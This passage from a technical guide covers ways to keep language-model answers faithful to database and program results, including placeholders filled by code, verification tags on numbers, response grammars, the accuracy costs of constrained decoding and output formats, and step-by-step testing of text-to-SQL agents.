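Even when a database or program returns the right result, the final answer can be wrong, because in most systems a model writes the result out token by token. If a program calculates that revenue grew by 8.4%, the model will very probably write "8.4", but nothing prevents it from writing "8.6". The section on testing covers how often models make such copying errors.

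A model's written answer can also contradict a result it was given. *MetaRigor* (2026) describes a run in which a model assessing medical evidence called a calculator eight times. The calculator returned the correct rating every time, and the software added each rating to the model's input, but the model's final text contradicted four of them. In one case, the model changed "serious" to "not serious" after leaving out one of the criteria. Eight calls are too few to estimate how often this happens.

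Long results cause further errors. Suppose a query finds 4,000 overdue invoices, and the software passes only the first 50 to the model to save space. The model may then report the largest of those 50 as the largest of all 4,000. It may also attach an amount to the wrong customer. *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (2026) cites earlier research in which models linked numbers to the wrong things, especially in long inputs.

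A builder can have code insert the values, check the values the model wrote, or restrict the whole sentence to wordings that fit the result.

### Placeholders filled by code

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, describe SymGen, in which the model writes the names of fields instead of their values. For the revenue question, it might write:

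`Revenue grew by {{ growth }}% to {{ revenue_2025 }} million.`

Ordinary code then replaces each placeholder with the stored value, which gives "Revenue grew by 8.4% to 412 million." This guarantees that every inserted value matches the field named in its placeholder. The model can still type a number as text, so the builder also has to scan the draft and reject any digits outside a placeholder. If a placeholder names a field that doesn't exist, SymGen prints "undefined", which at least makes the error visible.

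The researchers tested whether placeholders make text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worse. They scored overlap with reference texts on a scale from 0 to 100. When GPT-4 had examples to follow, placeholders raised its score for short biographies from 32.4 to 36.8 but lowered its score for basketball reports, whose data had far more fields, from 9.1 to 7.0. On 32 questions about company finances, placeholders lowered the share of acceptable answers from 94% to 66% for GPT-3.5 and from 94% to 88% for GPT-4. Today's models are much stronger, so the loss is probably smaller now.

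In 20 basketball reports, at least 99.5% of the models' placeholders named the right field. The researchers also tried searching the finished text for each stored value and linking it to the matching field, but only 35% to 46% of those links were correct, because many fields in a basketball table contain the same number. Having the model name the field as it writes is therefore a more reliable way to show where each number came from.

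SymGen can display these links to readers, who point at a number to see its source. In a test of this feature, 60 people each checked four basketball reports, two with links and two without. The researchers had put an error in some reports by switching a placeholder to another field with a similar value. The links reduced the average checking time by 20% and made people 5% more confident in their judgements, but people were no better at finding the errors. The faulty reports all satisfied the placeholder guarantee, since each number still matched the field it came from.

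SymGen's placeholders can include simple arithmetic, such as adding two scores. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) goes further with a system for AI agents that write research papers. For each number, the agent writes a short program, called a recipe, that calculates the value from the raw data. In one mode, the agent puts a placeholder in the text, and software runs the recipe and prints the rounded result. The recipe can't contain the printed number and can only read data files that existed before the agent started writing.

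Like any program, a recipe can still compute the wrong quantity. One recipe counted 14 data series, but two were variants of others, so the sentence should have given 12.

### Checking numbers before display

A builder can instead let the model write the numbers and have software check them before the user sees them. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes such a protocol, developed at the World Bank. The database returns each value in a record called a claim, which also contains an identifier, an indicator, a country, a year and a unit. The model must enclose each number in a tag that identifies the claim it came from.

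For example, a claim might be that the Philippines' economy grew by 5.7% in 2024. Let v be the number the model wrote, converted to the claim's unit, and v* the stored value. The builder chooses which of four rules to allow.

| Rule | The number passes if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | v = v* | "5.7" for 5.7 |
| Rounded | v and v* are equal after rounding to d decimals | "6" for 5.7, if d = 0 |
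| Alias | v · s = v* for a permitted scale s | "5.7 thousand" for 5,700 |
| Tolerance | v differs from v* by no more than a set amount, and the text includes a word such as "about" | "about 5.8" for 5.7, if the limit is 0.2 |

The verification relation combines these rules. For a tagged number t, a claim c and the builder's policy Π:

R(t, c; Π) = 1 if at least one rule allowed by Π holds, and 0 otherwise

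If R = 1, the software displays the number and marks it as verified. If the check fails, it displays a warning. A number without a tag appears with no mark, even if it is correct.

Solatorio proves several properties of the protocol. Soundness means every number marked as verified matches a stored claim under an allowed rule. The fail-closed property means a number stays unverified if it has no tag, if its tag refers to a claim that doesn't exist, or if it fails the check. Both follow almost directly from how the software assigns the marks, so they hold only if that software works correctly. The model can't make a number verified by typing a tick beside it, but a reader might mistake that tick for the real mark, so the builder should remove such symbols from the model's text.

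The choice of rule matters. In Solatorio's demonstration, the database stored the Philippine figure as 5.69201612823412. The model wrote 5.69, and the exact rule produced a warning. The rounding rule has the opposite problem because it rounds both numbers. If it allows rounding to whole numbers, the model can write 6.4 for 5.7, since both round to 6. Nguyen and Bagci use a better rule. If the printed number has d decimals, it must satisfy

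|v* − v| ≤ ½ · 10⁻ᵈ

This accepts 5.69, 5.7 and 6 for the Philippine figure but rejects 6.4.

Solatorio's protocol doesn't cover values calculated from several claims, such as ratios. Nguyen and Bagci check these by rerunning the recipe behind each number. To test when the check should run, they planted 138 errors in 24 papers and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 revise each paper under different conditions.

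| How the check ran | Planted errors left per paper | Agent's turns per paper |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| The agent could choose to run it | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| Software reported failures after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| Software refused edits that failed | 0 | 19.9 |
| Software filled in placeholders | 0 | 7.8 |

Offering the check to agents made almost no difference, but when it ran automatically, no planted errors remained, even when the prompt told agents not to weaken the paper's main results. The test was favourable because every planted error was in a number that already had a correct recipe. Agents also added fewer numbers when each one needed a recipe, about 13 per paper instead of 31.

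### A correct number about the wrong country

Suppose the model writes this sentence, using the claim about the Philippines:

`Thailand's economy grew by <claim id="clm_7ef6">5.7</claim>% in 2024.`

The software looks up the claim and finds v* = 5.7. The model wrote 5.7, so v = v*, and the number passes even the exact rule. The claim is about the Philippines, but none of the four rules checks the country, so the software marks the number as verified even though the sentence is false. The same would happen if the model gave the wrong year or described the figure as inflation. Soundness still holds, because it requires only that the number match a stored claim. Readers could find the mistake by pointing at the mark and reading the claim's details, but many won't.

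Such errors are common in papers written by AI agents. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined 211 reported results from such papers and found 53 without proper support. For 47 of the 53, the number appeared in the agent's files but described something else. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average, and another took the value 1.57 from a line recording how long a step took. A check that only looked for the number somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported results.

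*VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) describes a stricter check for explanations of credit card recommendations. The model lists the evidence, names and numbers behind each claim, and software checks that they all exist in the data and that the evidence is of the right type. For example, a claim that one card is better than another must cite a comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no number errors on its first attempt, but 47.9% of its claims failed, almost all because they cited the wrong type of evidence. Many of those claims may still have been true. The software checks only what the model lists, so it misses any number that appears in the text but not in the list.

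Comparing the words around a number with the name of its source can catch more errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that does this and also tests whether slightly different numbers would match equally well. It approved 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those were supported. But it failed to approve another 80 supported results, so a builder shouldn't assume a rejected result is wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 95% of the supported results, but also 19 of the 47 taken from the wrong source. On 129 results not used to tune the checker, the two methods agreed on 52, and 51 of those were right.

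Code can also prevent the error by inserting the subject together with the value. The model would write `{{ claim }}` instead of `{{ value }}`, and the software would replace it with "GDP growth in the Philippines in 2024 was 5.7%". The model could still put this in a paragraph about Thailand, but the reader would see that it didn't belong there. Inserting whole claims makes the prose stiffer, especially in a paragraph with many numbers.

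### Choosing among true responses

*The Whole Truth and Nothing But the Truth* (Fang, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a calendar assistant that answers questions such as "Do I have any meetings tomorrow?" and restricts every word of its response. The method, dataflow transduction, turns a computation into a grammar of permitted responses.

1. The system translates the question into a program that looks up tomorrow's events and runs it.
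2. Software compares the program with a set of handwritten rules. A matching rule supplies a sentence pattern, such as "I found {number} event {date}. It's {event}."
3. Other rules supply ways to describe each part, so the date could appear as "tomorrow" or "on Monday".
4. The patterns and descriptions form a grammar made for this one result.
5. The model chooses a response, with a mask that enforces this grammar.

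If every rule describes the computation truthfully, every response the model can choose is true to the result. The response can also describe what the system did. If the user asks for a meeting with Sarah Smith and the system mishears the name, the user can notice the mistake from "I've booked a meeting with Tara Smith" but not from "I've booked it." A builder can write the rules so that the response always includes the name.

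The researchers asked crowdworkers to judge responses to 297 requests. The table shows the percentage of responses that passed each test.

| Method | Grammatical | Relevant | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the grammar | 62.3% | 90.9% | 92.3% |
| Model without the grammar | 98.7% | 93.3% | 82.2% |
| Model choosing from the grammar | 99.0% | 96.6% | 91.6% |
| Reference responses | 99.0% | 98.0% | 92.3% |

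The grammar made responses more truthful. The model made them more fluent by helping to avoid errors such as "I found 2 event on Monday", which the grammar allowed because its rule didn't check whether the noun should be plural. Even the reference responses scored only 92.3% for truthfulness, a shortfall the researchers attributed to bad data, mistakes by the crowdworkers and tied votes. The model was small and old, so a current one would probably make fewer false statements without the grammar, but there would still be no guarantee that it made none.

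The model doesn't have to see the result to choose a response. When the researchers removed the result from the model's input, the share of responses identical to the reference fell from 47% to 27% without the grammar, but only from 56% to 54% with it. For the 4,000 invoices, code could find the largest one and put it into the grammar, and the model would never need to read the list.

The main drawback is having to write the rules. For questions about calendar events, the team needed 187 rules, which they wrote in a matter of hours. They needed 14 for a separate set of dialogues. A system that answers questions about a whole company would need many more, and it would give no response to a question that no rule covers.

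*Truth-Aware Decoding* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2025) proposes filtering a model's next tokens with checks against a knowledge base. One of its proofs assumes that these checks are sound and complete, which is hard to achieve for ordinary prose.

### The words around a number

Unless the software restricts the whole sentence, the model still chooses most of the words. In "Revenue rose only 8.4% because of higher prices," the figure can be exact while the other words are wrong.

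| Word | What would support it | What code can do |
|---|---|---|
| "rose" | The 2025 figure is higher than the 2024 figure | Choose the verb from the sign of the change |
| "only" | Growth fell short of some expectation | Allow the word only below a limit that a person has set |
| "because" | The source states the cause | Block the word, or allow it only in a quotation from the source |

In Solatorio's demonstration, for example, the model wrote that Philippine growth was "projected to be" 5.69%, but nothing in the database record described the figure as a projection. The software warned about the rounding but did not check the word "projected".

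*Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that fixes some of these words before the model writes. Software turns statistical results into a list of permitted claims, each with its source, numbers, direction of effect and a limit on how strongly the text may state it. Code prints the numbers and the direction, and the model writes only short passages to connect them.

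The researchers compared this with a template in which the model chose the values and code printed them, much as with placeholders. They used medical trials in which a treatment had increased or decreased some outcome. People checked 120 reports from each system.

| System | Reports that reversed the direction |
|---|---|
| Model writes freely | 14 |
| Model fills in a template | 17 |
| Software fixes each claim first | 0 |

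The model still described an increase as a decrease when code printed the numbers. Setting the direction in advance prevented this error, though the recorded direction has to be correct.

The model can still overstate results in the connecting passages. In reports on brain scans, the system averaged 0.75 strongly worded sentences with no qualification, compared with 2.25 for the template. The model receives instructions to write cautiously, but no mask enforces them.

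### Missing rows and caveats

An answer can also mislead by leaving something out. If a query finds 30 overdue invoices and the answer lists five, all five amounts can be exact, and checks on individual numbers would not detect that the other 25 are missing. Code can print "Showing 5 of 30" so that the reader doesn't mistake this for the full list, or it can print the whole table and leave only the commentary to the model.

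A grammar that allows only true responses can still allow one that omits useful information. When a user asked Fang and colleagues' assistant to find any events from the previous March, it replied, "Looks like it." This was true, since the calendar contained one event, but hardly useful. The reference response gave the event's name, date and time. Once someone notices such a problem, a builder can remove the pattern from the rules without retraining the model.

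When a model selects which findings to report, its selection can change between runs. In Fan and colleagues' tests on brain scans, repeated template reports based on the same results shared 61.1% of their numbers. Fixing the claims in advance raised this to 98.5%, although a consistent report can still leave out the same important finding every time.

Caveats are harder to protect because they often come from a different part of the analysis. In one of the brain studies, 10,041 connections between brain regions differed between obese people and people of normal weight. Only 8 remained after the researchers adjusted for body mass index, which they had also used to form the groups. The first number alone would therefore be misleading evidence that obesity has an effect separate from body mass index. A model that selects which values to report could give the 10,041 correctly and omit the 8.

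Fan and colleagues prevent this by storing both numbers in one claim, so the software can't print the first without the second. The same method works for simpler caveats. If a revenue figure is provisional, its placeholder can print "412 million (provisional)". This guarantees that the caveat appears with the number, as long as someone has recorded the caveat in the source.

Automatic filters can cause omissions too. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes a system that drops any claim the writing model labels as unsourced. This removes unsupported statements, but if the model mislabels a sourced caveat, the filter removes that too. Keeping the sentence with a visible warning, as Solatorio does with numbers, would avoid this.

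### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it guarantees | What the model can choose | What people have to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | Each inserted value matches the named field | The fields and all other words | Clearly named fields and a scan for typed numbers |
| Checking before display | Each number marked as verified matches a stored claim | All the words and numbers | Claims with identifiers and a rule for each kind of number |
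| Grammar built from the computation | The whole response is one that the rules allow | Only among the permitted responses | Rules for every kind of computation |

If the system answers only a few kinds of question, writing the rules is probably worth the effort. Placeholders suit longer reports better, because the model can still organise the text and explain the figures. Checking before display is the easiest method to add to an existing chatbot, but it relies on readers to notice which numbers have no mark.

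A builder can also use different designs for different parts of an answer. For the revenue question, code could print "Revenue was 8.4% higher in 2025 than in 2024 (412 million, up from 380 million)". The model could then add a paragraph of commentary, with placeholders for any numbers, under a heading that labels it as AI-written.

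## What the restrictions cost in accuracy, coverage and speed

Schemas, quotation rules and placeholders work by limiting what a model can write. These limits can also make the right answer less likely or impossible, and enforcing them can take extra time.

### How a mask distorts probabilities

Suppose a workshop's schema permits two values for the reported fault, "seal missing" and "leak at pump". A mechanic reports that fluid is getting past the pump's seal, so "leak at pump" is correct. The model can start with `seal` or `leak`. When it writes freely, it usually follows `seal` with `leaking`, which the schema doesn't permit.

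| Opening | Probability | Chance that free writing ends in a valid value | Permitted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: `seal` | 0.6 | 10% | "seal missing" |
| B: `leak` | 0.4 | 90% | "leak at pump" |

A mask permits both openings because either can lead to a valid value. The decoder picks `seal` 60% of the time, and the mask then blocks `leaking` and leaves only `missing`. The system reports a missing seal in 60% of cases, although the model gave that value a probability of only 6%.

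A builder would usually prefer to sample from the model's distribution conditioned on the grammar. This keeps the model's probabilities for complete outputs, removes the invalid outputs, and scales the rest to add up to 1. If p(y) is the model's probability for a complete output y, and L is the set of valid outputs, then

p(y | L) = p(y) / Σ p(z), summing over all z in L

Valid outputs that open with A have a combined probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and those that open with B have 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Among valid outputs, the probability of opening with A is therefore 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36), or 14%, compared with 60% under the mask. A decoder that always picks the most probable permitted token does even worse, because it opens with `seal` every time.

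*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) defines the future validity Φ(v) of a token v as the probability that the model, writing freely after v, will end with a valid output. To sample from the model's distribution conditioned on a valid output, a decoder must pick each permitted token with probability proportional to p(v) · Φ(v). A mask uses p(v) alone, so it is exact only when every permitted token has the same future validity.

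That condition roughly holds for the insurer's schema, because after either `approved` or `denied` the model would probably close the quotation mark and finish. Conditioning would therefore give about the same three-to-one split as masking and wouldn't help with the pending claim. Conditioning helps only when the model already assigns a good share of the probability to a faithful answer that the schema permits.

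Nie and colleagues measured the distortion as the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In the workshop example it is 0.46. For Qwen3-8B and small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid outputs, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. An easy precaution is to list the permitted values in the prompt, since the model should then start fewer values that it can't finish.

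### Correcting the distortion

Discarding invalid outputs and trying again avoids the distortion. In the workshop example, where 42% of unconstrained outputs are valid, this takes 2.4 attempts on average, but with some grammars it takes hundreds.

Other resampling methods use failed samples to adjust later ones. ASAp, for example, records dead ends and makes later samples less likely to enter them. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, tested it on 14 grammars for short logical formulas. ASAp took 16.6 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking. With a limit of 100 samples, it came closer than masking to the conditioned distribution on only 3 of the 14 grammars. With a full SQL grammar, it took about 84 minutes to produce one output.

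A decoder can also estimate future validity before it picks each token. Nie and colleagues proved that computing future validity exactly is as hard as counting the solutions to a logic problem, for which nobody knows a fast method. On small grammars for balanced brackets, where exact computation is feasible, it removed 97% of the distortion. An estimate that looks one token ahead removed 14% and slowed generation by less than 1%, but it increased the distortion for some JSON schemas.

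Özgü and colleagues' own method, SHIM, learns the estimate in advance. For each grammar, the model writes 1,000 outputs without a mask, and software labels each one valid or invalid. A small statistical model then learns to predict validity from the candidate token and the position in the grammar, which the masking engine already tracks. During generation, the decoder multiplies the probability of each permitted token by this prediction. Blocked tokens stay blocked, so this does not affect the guarantee.

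The simpler version of SHIM came closer than masking to the conditioned distribution on 12 of the 14 grammars. It took 2.5 seconds per output, less than masking, probably because it avoids openings that force a long ending. It was less reliable on SQL, where plain masking was more accurate on the one test query that combined two tables. SHIM also has to be fitted to each grammar separately. This takes at most five minutes, but a schema that lists current customers may need a new fit whenever the list changes.

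*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) changes the language model itself, training small Llama models to favour the better of the outputs they generate under the mask. An untrained copy of the model scores each output on how probable it is given the input and how well the input can be reconstructed from it. The second score penalises vague outputs that would suit any input. Because the scores come from this copy, the training needs no correct answers written by people.

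Across three tasks and three model sizes, the training raised scores by an average of 9.8 points over picking the most probable permitted token, without adding computation per answer. Searching over three candidate outputs at once, a method GENRE also uses, takes about three times as much generation, but it sometimes scored higher than training. When the largest model extracted names from news text, training raised its score from 75 to 79, while the untrained model reached 86 with the search. Each new grammar also requires new training.

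### Whether a format makes models reason worse

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in a format such as JSON, and that stricter formats reduced accuracy more. Much of the later research tried to fix the decoder.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested whether the decoder causes the loss of accuracy. Each model answered the same questions with no format requested, with a prompt that requested a format, and with that prompt plus a mask. The study covered ten models, four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX), and tasks in mathematics, science, logic and writing.

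For the six open models, the format request alone lowered accuracy on the reasoning tasks by an average of 3.9 points, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and 36 of those showed it even without the mask. The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but the accuracy figures don't reflect this gain because Lee and colleagues counted correct answers even when their format was broken.

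Length may partly explain this. The formatted answer was shorter than the free-form one in 71% of comparisons, and correct answers became wrong most often where the length changed most. The models seem to have left out reasoning steps to fit the format.

Most of the newer closed models lost almost no accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano scored slightly higher on average when the prompt requested a format, and enforcing JSON lowered their scores little or not at all. The exception was GPT-5.4 nano with enforced formats other than JSON. In mathematics, it lost 59 points with XML and 29 with LaTeX. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training in structured output covered only JSON.

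When five models had to write directly in LaTeX, their scores on open-ended writing also fell, by 5 to 16 points out of 100. Using software to remove the LaTeX commands before grading barely changed these lower scores, so the writing itself had become worse.

### Why three studies disagree

Two other studies found much larger losses.

| Study | Models | Baseline | How the format was imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
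| Lee and colleagues | Six open models (3 to 32 billion parameters) and four closed ones | Free writing | A request, then a mask |
| Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax* | Open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters | JSON requested in the prompt | A mask |
| Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format* | Closed Claude and GPT models | Free step-by-step reasoning | A request, JSON mode or a forced tool call |

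Ray found that enforcing JSON with a mask made answers less accurate than only requesting it. Across 15,000 outputs from three small models, the mask raised the share of valid JSON from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. For a program that can use only valid JSON, the loss was much smaller, from 12.0% correct to 11.0%, because many of the correct answers in the unmasked runs were in broken JSON.

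The schema in that test had no field for reasoning, so with a mask, the models had to answer at once. Lee and colleagues' formats included a place to reason, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Fan found the same effect in a much larger model, GPT-4o, which solved 56% of hard mathematics problems when it reasoned freely, 59% with a short schema that included a reasoning field, and 17% with a schema that had only an answer field.

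Ray's other main result comes from a test in which Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid with or without the mask, but the share with correct details fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with the mask on. Nearly all the errors were in the duration. One request for a 30-minute meeting produced an entry for 180 minutes. This drop is harder to explain, because a mask has almost nothing to block when a model's output is already valid, and so should change very little. The engine may have imposed something else, such as a fixed order of fields, but Ray does not identify a cause. The accuracy of another model, SmolLM2, depended on which of two engines enforced the same schema, so builders should test the engine they plan to use.

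Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved why a correct mask shouldn't make the right answer less likely. Let y* be the correct answer and Zₜ the combined probability of the permitted tokens at step t on the way to it. If the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same, and the schema permits y*, then

P(y* with the mask) = P(y* without the mask) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ)

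At each step, masking divides the probability of each allowed token by Z, the total probability the model gave to all allowed tokens. Z is never greater than 1, so masking can only raise the probability of an allowed answer y* or leave it unchanged. In tests on eleven open models, masking consistently matched or beat free decoding when the prompt and expected format were identical.

But the mask can raise the probability of a wrong answer even more. In the workshop example, it raises the correct answer, "leak at pump", from 0.36 to 0.40 and the wrong answer, "seal missing", from 0.06 to 0.60. Software would reject the 58% of outputs that are invalid without the mask, but nothing rejects the masked outputs, most of which are wrong. A builder should therefore count valid but wrong outputs separately, as Ray did.

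The disagreement about closed models is easier to resolve. Fan found that Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on hard mathematics fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it had to use a long JSON format, while Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same model. Fan's 1,774-character instructions required the known values, the approach and a check of each step, and 49% of the answers reached the output limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the same as in Lee and colleagues' tests, the loss shrank to 4.7 points. Haiku lost no accuracy with a short schema.

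Limits on output length can distort comparisons between answer formats. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested one small model on school mathematics problems. It scored 51.6% with a limit of 256 tokens and 93.2% with a limit of 1,024. A format that makes answers longer can therefore seem to impair reasoning when the model has simply run out of tokens.

Accuracy can fall even when answers stay within the length limit. GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% with Fan's long format, although none of its answers reached the limit, and raising the limit didn't help. Fan attributes such losses to formatting and reasoning competing for the model's limited capacity, so a format does harm when the task already takes nearly all of that capacity. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had capacity to spare, scored the same with and without the format. Even Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0%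 on competition problems, but the drop could be due to chance.

For open models, it is unsettled whether requesting a format or enforcing it with a mask does more harm. Lee and colleagues attribute more of the harm to the request, but Verma attributes more to the mask in a chapter titled "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request". The answer may differ between models, so builders should compare free writing, a format request and a mask on the model they plan to use. Most of these tests used mathematics or logic, and Lee and colleagues expect smaller losses when a model only extracts information.

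### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

The main remedy is to let the model reason without a format and apply the format only to the answer. A builder can do this in several ways:

- **Two calls.** The model answers in ordinary prose, and a second call puts the answer into the schema.
- **A thinking mode.** The model reasons in a hidden section before it writes the formatted answer.
- **A switch within one call.** The decoder leaves the model unconstrained until a set token appears, then turns on the mask.
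- **A reasoning field.** The schema starts with a free-text field, so the model reasons inside the format before it reaches the answer.

In Lee and colleagues' tests on open models, using two calls significantly improved accuracy over a single formatted answer in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2. Thinking improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and reduced it in 11. On the writing tasks, two calls recovered some of the lost quality, but thinking didn't reliably help.

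Fan had models reason before writing the JSON in the same response. This recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku at the lower output limit, and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. In Ray's small study of four models, the models answered 40.7% of questions correctly when they reasoned first, compared with 26.8% when the schema had only an answer field. Both methods produced valid output almost every time.

Making two calls roughly doubles the number of tokens, while switching within one call added fewer than 15 tokens in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. A reasoning field also needs no second call. *Prove What You Can* (2026) used such fields in a system that tests whether a conclusion follows from a text. The system's accuracy was within 0.1 points of ordinary step-by-step reasoning on one dataset and slightly higher on the others. It requested the format and checked it afterwards, and only 0.8% of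 responses needed repair. A builder who uses a reasoning field should check that the engine writes it before the answer.

The guarantee doesn't cover the free reasoning. Suppose a manual gives a service interval of 2,000 hours, and the model writes 1,500 in its reasoning. The second call can put 1,500 into a number field without breaking any rule. It may also miscopy the number from the reasoning, because the mask doesn't require the two to match.

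A builder can reduce both risks by including the source in the second call and using code to compare each final value with the draft and the source. The schema still needs a value such as "not stated". Without one, the second call may output an approval even if the draft correctly lists the claim as pending. If the system shows its reasoning to users, it should label that text as unchecked.

### Right answers the system can't give

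Nguyen and colleagues' proof assumes that the schema permits the correct answer. In one of their tests, the schema allowed only whole numbers of zero or more, which suited the school mathematics problems they used but would rule out an answer such as "2.5 hours". Tuccio and colleagues restricted the names in news text to a list of 8,804 values, so their system can't report anyone who isn't on it.

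Before running a model, a builder can measure how many correct answers the schema rules out. People write correct answers to a sample of real questions, and software checks how many of those answers the schema permits. If the schema rejects 6 out of 100, no model restricted to it can answer more than 94% of the sample correctly. The rejected answers also show which values or fields to add.

Quotation has a different limit. If one manual states, "Service the P-40 every 2,000 hours", and another states, "Service the P-44 every 1,500 hours", no sentence in either manual answers the question of which pump needs more frequent service. A system that can only quote has to print both sentences and let the user compare them. It has the same problem with totals, summaries of many passages, and questions about what a manual doesn't mention.

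A program could compare the two pumps' intervals if they are in a structured source. But a model writing a summary has to use at least some words of its own, and those aren't guaranteed to be faithful to the source.

Strict checks can also reject correct answers. Lee and colleagues first scored mathematics answers with fixed rules, which marked "10%" wrong when the reference was "10", and "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" wrong when it was "3,5,7". Of the answers that a model judge accepted, the rules rejected 3.3% of those in free form, 4.4% of those in JSON and 10.5% of those in Markdown. Switching to the judge reduced the measured loss in mathematics from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of that loss had come from the scoring.

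A working system can wrongly reject answers in the same way, especially long ones, since every value has to pass. Converting values to a standard form before comparing them prevents many false rejections, but the builder has to decide which differences are harmless. The judge accepted "864" for "864 in²", which is reasonable in a mathematics test but could mislead someone ordering sheet metal.

### What each design costs

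Masking doesn't have to slow a system down. In Özgü and colleagues' tests on logical formulas, each output took 3.0 seconds with masking and 3.4 with free writing. An engine can also save time by filling in text that the schema forces, such as field names, without running the model. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (Asadulaev, 2026) describes an engine that does this. On a laptop-class chip, it finished extraction tasks 1.2 to 1.3 times faster than a standard engine and gave the same answers. Repeated attempts and extra model calls usually add more time than masking does.

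| Design | What it guarantees | What it can't express | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar or schema mask | Every completed output fits the format | Answers outside the schema | Little, and sometimes a saving |
| Free writing with a check and retries | Every released output passes the check | Answers the check rejects | One model call per attempt |
| Free reasoning, then a mask | The final output fits the format, but the reasoning has no guarantee | Answers outside the schema | From a few extra tokens to about twice as many |
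| Verbatim quotation | The quoted words appear in the source | Comparisons, totals and summaries that the source doesn't state | Up to several seconds with a copying mask, almost none with a text search |
| Mandatory citation | Every sentence points to a real passage | Sentences without a source, unless the builder exempts them | Little, apart from rejected answers |
| Approved queries | An expert has checked the query | Questions that match no stored query | Little per answer, but experts' time in advance |
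| Model-written query or program | The result follows from the query or program | Questions whose data isn't in a structured source | The run itself, plus any repairs |
| Logic solver | The verdict follows from the translated rules and facts | Text that the system can't translate | Several model calls if translations have to agree |
| Placeholders | Each inserted value matches the named field | Values that no field or recipe supplies | Little |
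| Grammar built from the result | The whole response is one that the rules allow | Any statement without a rule | Little per answer, but people have to write the rules |

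## Testing a finished system step by step

A finished system passes each question through several steps, and one bad step can spoil the answer. A single score for the final answers doesn't show which step failed, so builders also need to measure each step separately. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (Rao, Swarnakar and Syed, 2026) does this for two agents that answer questions about 8.6 million Chicago crime records.

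### Two agents and one crime database

Both agents use the same model, gpt-oss-120b. The simple agent writes an SQL query, runs it and describes the result in words. The fuller agent adds a keyword filter, which rejects questions that don't seem to be about the database, and a validator, which checks each query with `EXPLAIN`. If the check fails, the model receives the error message and can try up to two more times.

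The researchers ran each agent five times with each of four prompts, for a total of 40 runs, and scored 96 questions in each run. The first prompt was a single sentence. The other three explained the database and gave ten rules for writing queries, and two of those also included worked examples. The table shows averages for the three prompts with rules.

| | Simple agent | Fuller agent |
|---|---|---|
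| Questions for which the agent wrote a query | 96 of 96 | 88 of 96 |
| Queries that ran without an error | 98.5% | 100% |
| Right results, out of all 96 questions | 92.2% | 86.8% |

The fuller agent did worse overall, although its retry loop got all 160 queries that failed the first check to run. Rao and colleagues don't report how many of the repaired queries returned the right result. Of the 160 failures, 146 came from the one-sentence prompt, which didn't tell the model to put the database's upper-case column names in quotation marks. With the other three prompts, which included the rules, only 14 of 1,320 queries needed repair, so the loop could make little difference.

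The filter rejected the same eight valid questions in every run. It accepted only questions that contained a phrase from each of two lists, such as "how many" from one and "crime" from the other. It rejected "Which year had the highest number of homicide offenses?" because the first list contained neither "which" nor "highest". The fuller agent therefore could not score above 88 out of 96, or 91.7%, however good its queries were.

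With the one-sentence prompt, the fuller agent did better, at 85.0% against 62.1%, because a third of the simple agent's queries failed to run. A safeguard's value therefore depends on how common the error is that it targets. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, states this as a condition. Let p be the probability that a step is right without the check, c the share of errors the check catches, r the share of those it repairs, f the share of right results it wrongly flags, and b the share of those it then spoils. The check helps if

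(1 − p) · c · r > p · f · b

Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right. A check that catches half of the ten errors and repairs 80% of those gains four right answers. If it also flags 10% of the right answers and spoils half of those, it loses 4.5, and the system would be better without the check. A filter that rejects questions outright loses every right answer it flags, so b is 1.

In each run, four to six questions got a wrong result from a query that ran normally, and neither safeguard prevented this. For example, one query for a question about districts with no homicides returned 23, while the reference query returned 4.

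### A right result, wrongly copied

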